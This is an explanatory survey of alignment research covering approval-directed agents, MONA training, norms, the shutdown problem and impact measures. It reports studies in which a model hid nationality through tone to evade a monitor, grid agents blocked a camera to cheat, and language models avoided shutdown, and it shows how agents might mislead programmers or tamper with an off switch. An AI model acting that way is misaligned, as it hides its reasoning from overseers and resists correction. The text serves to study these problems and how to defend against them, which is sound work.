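Christiano thinks act-based agents can tolerate mistakes. Even an AI with a very vague understanding of people can guess that its user would not approve of being killed. If its understanding is anywhere near right, it will also ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the user can then correct its remaining errors. He thinks a very wide range of behaviour around the right behaviour is good enough, so designers only need to get the AI somewhere within that range.

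Errors seem to matter more in a ranking of worlds. Suppose an AI scores each plan by the world it would produce, and the scores are accurate except for one plan in a million, which scores far too high. An AI that compares ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. An AI that searches ten million plans has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one, and will then choose one because its score is the highest.

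But the same calculation applies if the scores are predictions of approval. Ryan Carey makes a similar point in a comment on Christiano's essay. An AI that picks from actions like those people normally take might be safe even if its model of approval is rough. If it searches all possible actions for the highest predicted approval, it may find a strange and harmful one that the model overrates. This danger therefore seems to depend on how hard the AI searches, and not just on whether it scores actions or worlds.

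Christiano also reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get their utility function slightly wrong, and predict that they would approve of a plan that kills them. Christiano replies that people would find this prediction comically bad, and that an AI should easily predict that people won't generally endorse their own deaths. His reply seems plausible for death, but it is less reassuring about harms people have never considered, because the AI would have little evidence of what they would think.

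Rice notes two other doubts in *Possibility of act-based agents*. An approval-directed agent still maximises something, so it might trick its user into approving. And the best way to predict a user's judgement might be to create something goal-directed inside the AI, which could eventually take control.

Whether an AI gains by tricking its user depends on whether it seeks the user's future or current approval. If it maximises the approval it will eventually receive, it would do well to brainwash the user. If it asks what the user would think of the plan now, brainwashing scores badly, because people who haven't been brainwashed object to it. Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), compares this with human pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest, but he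 drops the plan when he imagines how appalled Hugh would be.

However, a capable AI might consider billions or trillions of plans, far more than people could inspect, so it would need a learned model of the user's judgement. Byrnes doesn't know how to keep such a model accurate. He offers Alex as evidence that minds can work this way, not as a design for an AI.

### Plans the user can't judge

An AI that invents new materials may have ideas that its user doesn't understand, and a faithful model of the user would have the same limitation. Christiano accepts that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, and thinks this is partly why they are robust. If people can't see how an action would help them, the AI doesn't take it. An overseer who had never heard of germs might reject an AI's advice that surgeons should wash their hands, unless the AI could explain why.

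Christiano hopes that people can keep up with the AI by using other AI systems to help them judge its actions, or by delegating the judging to people they trust. He thinks it would be fine for a person to take a few days over a decision that an AI makes in seconds. That might work for designing a bridge, but decisions in traffic can't wait, so somebody would have to approve a way of driving in advance. He intends the approach to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than today.

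### Training one step at a time

MONA, the method that discouraged a model from writing trivial tests in the previous section, is a way to train an AI on this kind of approval. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar and colleagues train the AI to choose the action a with the highest

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

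In the first section's example, a well person can take medicine to prevent illness. Taking it scores 8 today and taking nothing scores 10. If the overseer expects tomorrow to be worth 10 with the medicine and 7 without it, the totals are 18 and 17, so the AI recommends the medicine. The AI gets no further reward if the person turns out to be well tomorrow. The overseer still has to judge how much better it is to be well than ill, so MONA moves situation preferences from the AI's objective into the overseer's judgement.

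Farquhar and colleagues prove that this one-step method also finds the best policy if the overseer's estimates equal the value of what follows under that policy. If the estimates instead equal the value of what follows when a human expert takes over, the AI does at least as well as the expert from every state, so it can outperform an AI that just imitates the expert.

One of their experiments used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A language model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text.

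With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances in neutral or favourable terms, and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. It almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than would be possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationalities made no difference.

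The penalty doesn't seem to be why the model hid its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still only hinted. They suspect it already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

In another experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes to score twice, but the MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to finish the task. Even with very inaccurate estimates, some planning lengths produced good results without cheating.

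The overseer's estimates in the grid experiment came from a policy that already behaved well, which a real overseer wouldn't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced them with the predictions of simple learned classifiers. In the original experiment's published data, agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games, and MONA agents behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so this result is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

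### What the overseer's judgement costs

MONA can prevent an AI from learning good strategies that people don't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, top players at first thought one of its moves, now known as Move 37, was a blunder, but later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given the move a low score. Go's rules define winning exactly, so an AI learning the game wouldn't need to give up such moves. But if the reward may be wrong, a strategy people don't understand could be brilliant or could exploit the error, and people may be unable to tell which.

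With MONA, the overseer doesn't have to anticipate every trick. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that is told to make money and starts sending fraudulent emails. A scanner detects the malicious code in them. Ordinary training could teach the AI to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the AI gains nothing by compressing the code, because the overseer has no reason to think that compression helps. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix such exploits.

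The overseer must also judge actions by what they expect to happen, not by what did happen. When approval depended on actual results, the model again learned to exploit both steps, as the previous section described. The safest test is whether an action would help the overseer complete the task themselves, but this excludes plans that only the AI could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be better to ask how useful the action would be if the AI continued. An overseer could also consult better forecasters, for example through a prediction market. But traders might notice the hints in a rewritten loan application and predict a high score. The overseer would then approve of the application without knowing about the hints.

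### Harm from many approved steps

MONA can't stop an AI from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that just looks up the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. But a series of small steps can do harm that nobody notices at any single step.

Suppose an AI suggests that a person get groceries delivered, then take a weekly class online, then see friends by video in winter. The person agrees to each change because it is convenient. If each change lowers the score of a well day by 0.05 points, sixty of them lower it from 10 to 7, the same as a day behind the locked door in the first section. An AI trained with MONA has no incentive to plan such a series, because it gets no reward from later steps. The series could still happen by accident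 if each step looked good enough on its own.

Noticing this harm requires comparing situations, namely the person's life now and their life before the first change, even though the person approved of every action. The AI could ask every few months whether the person would like to reverse all the changes together. This would help them act on their preference between situations without the AI pursuing it for them.

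### Learning norms

An AI could also learn the norms that people expect each other to follow. Rohin Shah argues that ordinary AI research will continue to teach systems what to do, and that catastrophes happen when a system doesn't know what not to do. Children learn many rules of this kind, such as not littering and not taking other people's things. An AI might infer them from its surroundings, for example by seeing a clean carpet and concluding that people shouldn't walk on it in muddy shoes.

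Norms usually forbid some actions and leave a choice among the rest, so they needn't define a best world for an AI to aim at. They also belong to groups. A driver may not care which side of the road everyone uses, but cares very much that everyone uses the same one. Shah thinks norms may be easier to learn than values, because people already learn them fairly well. People would still decide society's goals and use AI to help reach them.

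But norms can fail in situations nobody anticipated. A robot with a strict rule against entering private property uninvited might leave someone in a burning flat. A norm can also fail when an AI follows it with superhuman skill. People are generally free to say interesting things, but an AI might use that freedom to produce speech so absorbing that listeners can't turn away. Shah thinks that norms would need to change about as fast as the world does, and that an AI with fixed norms would probably find ways around them.

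Some actions may have no rating. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, imagines an AI choosing among four options. Its rules rate one as fairly good and another as fairly bad, but don't cover the other two. The AI may do something wrong if it ignores the rules, but it may miss a much better option if it takes the fairly good one. It could ask a person what to do, but only if there is time and the person can judge the options.

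In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest choosing an AI's standards to fit its social role. A person's preferences change and can conflict between contexts, so "do what the user prefers" may not give a clear answer. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. They consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to compare everything on a single scale.

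A role can include preferences about situations. The good doctor in the previous section wants patients to be healthy but also needs their consent. An AI in a similar role could try to improve people's health within the role's limits. One might object that applying a standard such as "be a good assistant" to a new case requires much of the understanding of human values that norms were meant to make unnecessary. An AI that read its standards literally could follow every rule and still be useless or harmful.

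### Could an AI follow the rules and still be dangerous?

Designers might take their rules from *deontology*, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions. D'Alessandro argues that an AI could follow these theories faithfully and still threaten humanity, even though many of them strongly forbid harming people.

Many deontologists think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Suppose a typical life contains 100 points of good and 30 points of bad, and the AI gives harms five times the weight of benefits. Creating a person then scores 100 − 5 × 30 = −50, so by this weighting having children is wrong. Some philosophers, including David Benatar, argue on related grounds that people shouldn't have children.

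An AI that accepted this conclusion might refuse to help. But it might also expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to create huge numbers of new people. If its rules require it to minimise the wrongs it will ever commit, it could decide to disable humanity first. This is like the example of telling one lie today to avoid telling five next week, from the discussion of duties and outcomes. A more restrained AI might only try to persuade people to stop having children, but if it were persuasive enough, that could also lead to extinction.

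Giving harms only twice the weight of benefits would change the score to 100 − 2 × 30 = +40. D'Alessandro considers this, but warns that the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles consequentialism. Adding an absolute ban on catastrophic acts raises the earlier problem that almost every act carries some small risk. If the ban covers only acts above some level of risk, the AI still needs a way to choose when all its options are above that level. An AI that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction should choose the thousand deaths, but a ban on both acts gives it no reason to.

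D'Alessandro notes that if people found that their favourite moral theory permitted such disasters, they would probably doubt the theory, whereas an AI might just act on it. An approval-directed agent has some protection against this, because people would not approve of a plan to disable them. This protection works only if people understand the plan and the AI asks them before trying to change their minds.

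## Agents built to have no preference between situations

An AI that had decided to disable humanity would be much less dangerous if people could still switch it off. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) as a small model of the larger aim of building AI systems that let people correct them. The agent should act well whether or not somebody presses the button, and should have no preference between the two situations.

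### Why obeying the button isn't enough

Suppose an agent scores 10 if nobody presses its shutdown button and it finishes its work. If somebody presses the button, it scores 2 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. It rightly prefers to shut down once the button is pressed, so it will obey. But it also prefers the unpressed situation by 8 points, which gives it a reason to tamper. If the chance of a press is 50%, the agent's expected score without tampering is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Suppose it can cut that chance to 10% by misleading its programmers, but doing so leaves it time for only 9 points of work. Its expected score is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it misleads them.

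A bigger score for shutting down can reverse the problem by giving the agent a reason to get the button pressed. If shutting down scores 20, leaving the button alone has an expected score of 15. Giving up a point's worth of work to raise the chance of a press to 90% has an expected score of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose to make its programmers press the button.

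### Three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that extend this result to a wider class of agents. The first is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where its choice affects only the chance of a press. If the agent prefers what would happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one. If it prefers what would happen after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that

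- the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- it thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it expects to do or get next;
- it prefers a higher chance of whichever prospect it prefers;
- moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it;
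- it doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem shows that such agents are hard to build. It keeps the first two assumptions and adds *completeness*, which means that the agent ranks each prospect as better than, worse than or exactly as good as any other. If such an agent has no preference between two prospects, improving either one creates a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six. In the rest, it has a reason to hasten or delay its shutdown.

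Tampering takes time and energy, which might deter an agent that could be working instead. According to the third theorem, this deterrent gets weaker as agents become more patient. The theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and independence from other options, and that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when a press comes. If the agent is also patient enough to give up something now for a large enough gain later, it will sometimes do so to prevent or cause a press. For example, suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and considers a day without facts no better than being off. It will give up today's 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow.

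An agent that reliably does not tamper with the button must violate at least one of these assumptions. Designers could try to train it to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still use misleading arguments, a decoy button or copies of itself. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

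Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and the AI may also care about respecting requests. The theorems still apply to an AI that ignores both considerations, so the disagreement is about how likely such an AI is.

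Thorstad finds the experimental evidence limited. Jeremy Schlatter and others gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Instructing them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others. Thorstad points out that carrying on with the problems would have harmed nobody, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

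### Compensating the agent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. A clever AI could deal with the guard first, so Armstrong proposes to make it indifferent to the explosion. His method leaves the AI's utilities unchanged if the event doesn't happen. If the event does happen, the AI receives a compensation that makes the two cases equal on average. For the shutdown button, the new utility after a press is

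v = u − U(pressed) + U(unpressed),

where u is the original utility and each U is the average to expect in that case, given everything that happened beforehand.

In the example above, the compensation is 10 − 2 = 8. If p is the probability of a press, the agent expects

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (2 + 8) = 10,

whatever p is. Misleading the programmers would cost it a point and gain it nothing. It also still obeys the button, because after a press it scores 10 for shutting down and 8 for carrying on. This design escapes the theorems because the compensation depends on what the agent could otherwise have achieved, so its preferences do depend on what else is available.

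However, the compensation also removes any reason to prepare for a button press. Suppose a robot is carrying corrosive chemicals that will spill if it stops suddenly. Securing them first would take work that makes the robot lose one point, and the compensation leaves it no reason to do that work.

| | Nobody presses | Somebody presses | Pressed, with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the chemicals loose | 10 | −50 | 10 |
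| Secures the chemicals | 9 | 2 | 9 |

The robot leaves the chemicals loose even if someone will almost certainly press the button. It plans as if nobody ever will, because the compensation makes up for whatever goes wrong after the press.

For the same reason, it won't spend effort keeping the button working. If the wire comes loose, repairing it takes work and helps only if somebody presses the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists, as one aim of this research, that the AI should want to preserve its switch even if it can modify itself, but compensation alone doesn't achieve this.

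Armstrong warns that the formula can fail if the AI becomes certain how the event will turn out, because it then has to average over impossible cases. He therefore suggests connecting the explosives to something unpredictable, such as a quantum measurement. He also thinks an AI that improves itself would probably keep its indifference, but it might change its utilities in cases that the compensation doesn't cover.

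### Leaving the two situations unranked

Another way to escape the theorems is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent never ranks a short trajectory against a long one. If the fact-finding agent were trained this way, it would rank none of the 36 pairs.

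An agent has a preference here if it chooses the same option every time, and lacks one if it chooses at random. A POST agent would choose at random between a short run with five facts and a long run with four, and would still do so if the long run had only one. The two runs are therefore unranked rather than tied, since any small improvement to one of two tied runs would make the agent choose it every time.

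In response to the worry that an agent like this would resist shutdown half the time, Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, so each of its options gives every length some chance. Its choices should then follow a principle called *Neutrality*: if one option is better than another given some length, and at least as good given every length, the agent chooses it, however likely each length is. To get from POST to Neutrality, Thornley assumes that competent agents don't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes they have no preference between, just as you wouldn't bribe an ice cream seller to bias a spinning wheel if you didn't mind which flavour you won.

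In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) gave language models an exercise that shows what Neutrality requires. In the exercise, an AI is writing a speech for a mayor and can spend some of its time making an early shutdown less likely.

| | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the chances alone | Scores 4 (60% chance) | Scores 9 (40% chance) | 6.0 |
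| Changes the chances | Scores 3 (30% chance) | Scores 8 (70% chance) | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its average score changes the chances of each situation. A neutral agent compares scores only within each situation, 4 with 3 and 9 with 8, so it leaves those chances alone.

Neutrality doesn't settle choices that help at one length and hurt at another. Thornley derives a stronger principle for these, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up an option's expected utilities at all the lengths and ignores how likely the option makes each length. Suppose an agent can earn either $1 today or $3 tomorrow. The first option earns $1 whether or not the agent is shut down overnight, while the second earns nothing if it is and $3 if it isn't. The totals across the two lengths are $2 and $3, so the agent chooses the second option. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that they can't affect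 when they will die, but who still has reason to save money.

Unlike a compensated agent, this one prepares for shutdown. Using the robot's values from the table above, leaving the chemicals loose scores 10 − 50 = −40 and securing them scores 9 + 2 = 11, so the robot secures them.

### Recklessness and arrangements made in advance

A neutral agent can be reckless, because it ignores how its actions affect the chance of shutdown. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of shutdown overnight, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100 the next day. Honest work earns about $100 on average and theft about $3. But theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to count theft as bad.

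More worryingly, a neutral agent may arrange in advance to resist shutdown after good news. Suppose it has earned $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. On heads, it will run for another day and earn nothing. On tails, it could earn $3 more, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down first. Its average total is $2.50 across the cases where it runs for the extra day. Building a robot that cuts the chance of shutdown after tails to 20% would raise this average to $3.33, because more of those cases would follow tails. Its total after an early shutdown would still be $2, so under Neutrality it should build the robot.

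If the robot costs $1, the sum of the two figures falls from 4.50 to 3.33, and an agent that follows Neutrality+ doesn't build it. The proposal therefore depends on such arrangements being expensive enough. A neutral agent could also block the button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down.

### Could someone exploit the gaps?

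Unranked pairs seem to expose an agent to a money pump, like the one that cost the pizza customer three dollars. A POST agent with a long run and five facts could swap it for a short run with three facts, and then swap that for a long run with four. It has no preference against either swap, but together they leave it with one fewer fact. An agent that noticed this might decide to rank everything, and so acquire a preference about shutdown.

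Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by never accepting a long run that is worse than one it gave up. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect a present choice in this way. But a designer only needs the agent to behave this way, whether or not doing so is rational.

### Training agents to be neutral

To train a POST agent, researchers have it play the same game many times without letting it remember which lengths it chose before. They then pay it less for lengths it has chosen often. This method has the name DReST, short for *discounted reward for same-length trajectories*. In a game about collecting coins, the reward for a coin worth c is

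λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current round, a is how many earlier rounds had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a round of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, the reward in round two is multiplied by about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first length and by about 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't deliberately alternate. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible within it. The method was tested on simple agents in a single small grid.

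Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids, each with coins and a button that delayed shutdown, and tested them on 200 new grids. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same time until shutdown and 1 means choosing two times equally often. Agents with ordinary training scored 0, and DReST agents scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. The DReST agents collected 74% of the coin value available in the time they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random helped prevent overfitting.

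They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written tasks that offered a choice between a shorter and a longer run. Before training, the probability of choosing the longer run was 99.5% for Qwen and 79% for Llama. After training, it was close to 50% for both models on new tasks, and both almost always chose the better result for each length.

The mayor's speech was one of 500 prompts that tested whether this training also led to Neutrality. The average probability of accepting a lower score to influence shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, accepting a lower score was the most likely answer to more than half of the prompts for each model. Afterwards, it was the most likely answer to fewer than 1% of the prompts for Qwen and to none for Llama. But Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown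 when doing so left its score unchanged or improved it at every length. It may have learned partly to avoid answers about influencing shutdown, rather than to compare scores at each length.

A 23% or 30% chance of interfering would be far too high in a powerful AI, and the models tested were small and were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that training agents to satisfy POST robustly might be as hard as aligning them with human preferences, in which case POST would be a poor safeguard. POST's supporters expect this training to be easier because the rule is simple and trainers can readily observe when a run ends. The researchers have not yet tested this by comparing POST with other training targets.

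### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that these tests hide a loss of performance, because they compare an agent's results only with what was possible in a game of the length it chose. In one of Thorstad's grids, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. A neutral agent chooses the longer game half the time, and would still do so if the longer game contained a thousand coins.

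Thorstad compares this agent to a person who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail. The student who decided that studying was pointless whether she passed or failed made the same mistake. A neutral agent is designed to reason this way. It treats the time of its shutdown as something it can't influence, so it doesn't try to. The drawback is that it won't give up even a minute's work to get the extra hour it needs to finish something important. People who want it to have that hour can still give it that hour themselves.

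### Beyond shutdown

Designers could group trajectories by something other than length, such as whether a person is well or ill. In the medical example, a well day scores 10 and a treated ill day scores 4. Suppose a vaccine lowers the score by a point either way but cuts the chance of illness from 50% to 10%. The vaccine raises the average score from 7 to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4. An AI that was neutral about health would compare 10 with 9 for well days and 4 with 3 for ill days, so it would never offer the vaccine. It also wouldn't lock the front door to prevent infections, or do any work to make the person ill.

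Neutrality suits shutdown better than health because people want to decide for themselves whether to shut an AI down. Shutdown is also easier to define. Thornley treats it as the arrival of a particular signal. Being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown, so a neutral robot can still wait for a gap in the traffic. It would be harder to define exactly when somebody becomes ill or when their political opinions have changed, although many people might want an AI to be neutral about their opinions.

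An AI that is neutral about health could still help with prevention if its score included following requests. If doing what the person asks is worth 2 points whether or not they later fall ill, giving a requested vaccine scores 11 on a well day, compared with 10 for not giving it, and 5 on an ill day, compared with 4. The AI would then vaccinate only the people who ask for it.

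## Measuring impact by world-states or by what people can still do

A robot can do exactly what it was asked and still cause damage that nobody thought to forbid. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that has to cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward covers only speed, the robot will break the vase. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would then need separate penalties for lamps, carpets and other things it might damage.

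An *impact measure* replaces this list with a single penalty for changing things. At each step the robot receives

r − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the current state and some baseline, and β sets how much that distance matters. The robot doesn't need to know what people think of vases, only how to do its task with less disruption. If the task is to make an omelette, the reward should outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs. The second or two that the robot saves by walking through the vase should not. And unlike path-specific objectives, this approach doesn't require designers to pick out in advance the things the AI mustn't influence.

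*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a further reason to limit change. Designers can correct a faulty reward after they see a mistake, but this won't repair an expensive machine the robot has already broken.

However, the penalty also applies to changes people want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot asked for coffee. The robot might buy a cup instead of making one, because making coffee affects the water and the coffee maker.

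### Change compared with what?

The most obvious baseline is the robot's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. The robot only has to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. With this baseline, two of the three distance measures they tried led the robot to take the sushi off the belt, because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten. In a simulation from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a robot penalized for departing from the starting state immediately broke a moving toy train, which kept the train where it was.

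Here the impact measure is itself a situation preference, because it ranks situations by how close they are to the start. It doesn't distinguish between changes the robot causes and changes people cause. The robot therefore interferes with people for the same reason that the health maximiser locked the front door.

The *inaction* baseline is the state that would have arisen if the robot had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot loses points for every step the vase stays intact after that. If the vase would have broken after 5 of the 20 steps and the penalty is 2 points a step, a robot that saves the vase loses 2 × 15 = 30 points and ends with 20. If the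 robot instead collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back, so that the vase breaks two steps late, the robot ends with 46. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, and several of their simulated robots did it.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares the effects of the robot's action with what would have happened if it had done nothing on that step only. The robot is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing keeps the vase safe, and putting it back would incur a new penalty. The comparison has to include later steps, because the vase doesn't break as soon as the robot puts it on the belt.

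| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase that the robot should save |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the customer | Saves it |
| Inaction | Leaves it alone | Saves it, then often puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Saves it |

Stepwise inaction works better because it compares actions within the same situation, instead of favouring situations that resemble the start or would have arisen without the robot.

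However, doing nothing can be a poor standard. If a robot driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this robot would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. It might also be penalized for a crash as soon as it sets off, even if it then drives perfectly. A better standard would be "keep following the road", but somebody would have to define one for every task.

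### Counting the states that remain reachable

Designers also have to choose how to measure distance from the baseline. One option is to use how hard it would be to return to it. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase it can break a hundred more with no added penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which looks at every state the world could be in:

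d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

The sum runs over all N possible states s, and R(x, s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to other states.

Suppose a room has two vases and the robot can stand in two places. Each vase is intact or broken, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A state counts as 1 if the robot can ever reach it and 0 otherwise. With both vases intact, the robot can reach all eight states, and the penalty is the fraction of these it can no longer reach. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 6/8 = 0.75.

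Breaking the second vase now adds a penalty, but a smaller one than breaking the first. With a hundred vases, the penalty would still be 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them. That seems much too lenient. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. The measure would then need some of the information about people's preferences that it was meant to do without.

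### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, asks how an action changes the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner and colleagues give the robot several auxiliary reward functions besides its real one. If Qᵢ(s,a) is the most it could expect to earn under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, then

penalty(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,nothing)|.

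Each term of the penalty is the absolute value of the action's advantage over doing nothing, under one auxiliary goal. The robot divides the penalty by Σ Qᵢ(s,nothing), multiplies it by a constant λ, and subtracts the result from its reward.

Suppose the robot with the vase in its path has two auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Does nothing | Walks through the vase | Walks around it |
|---|---|---|---|
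| Keep the vase intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stand by the window | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Walking through the vase has a penalty of 10 + 1 = 11, and walking around it has a penalty of 0 + 1 = 1. Dividing each by 10 + 6 = 16 gives about 0.69 and 0.06. If λ is 1, the robot takes the short path through the vase only if doing so gives at least 0.63 more reward than walking around it.

In this example, one auxiliary goal mentions the vase, but Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals in their experiments at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They argue that this works because very different goals tend to depend on the same things. For example, a broken machine makes it harder to make any kind of widget, so a robot that protects its ability to pursue random goals probably also protects its ability to pursue the right one.

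Turner and colleagues penalise the robot for becoming *more* able to do things in order to discourage it from disabling its off switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the robot is on, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. If people are about to switch the robot off, doing nothing earns 1 point, while disabling the switch earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A penalty that counts only losses of ability would ignore this gain, but AUP penalises the robot 9 points for it.

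If the shutdown is two steps away, the robot could do nothing now and disable the switch on the next step, so most of the difference disappears. The simplest version of AUP failed such a test. The full version compares what happens if the robot goes on doing nothing for several more steps. It passed that test and four others, including tests like the sushi and conveyor-belt vase examples. Versions that used another baseline or counted only losses each failed at least one of the five. Krakovna and colleagues caution that penalising gains as well as losses can make it harder for an AI to bring about changes people want.

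Someone also has to choose λ, and Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the robot does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, which guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

Researchers have also begun to test language models for side effects. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do each other favours, some of which would harm an absent team. Penalising that harm cut the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also did fewer favours overall (70.5% instead of 77.5%). *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether models will accept a stated loss to avoid killing an animal. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, so these models had not learned to avoid all side effects equally.

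### Is the world-state the wrong thing to measure?

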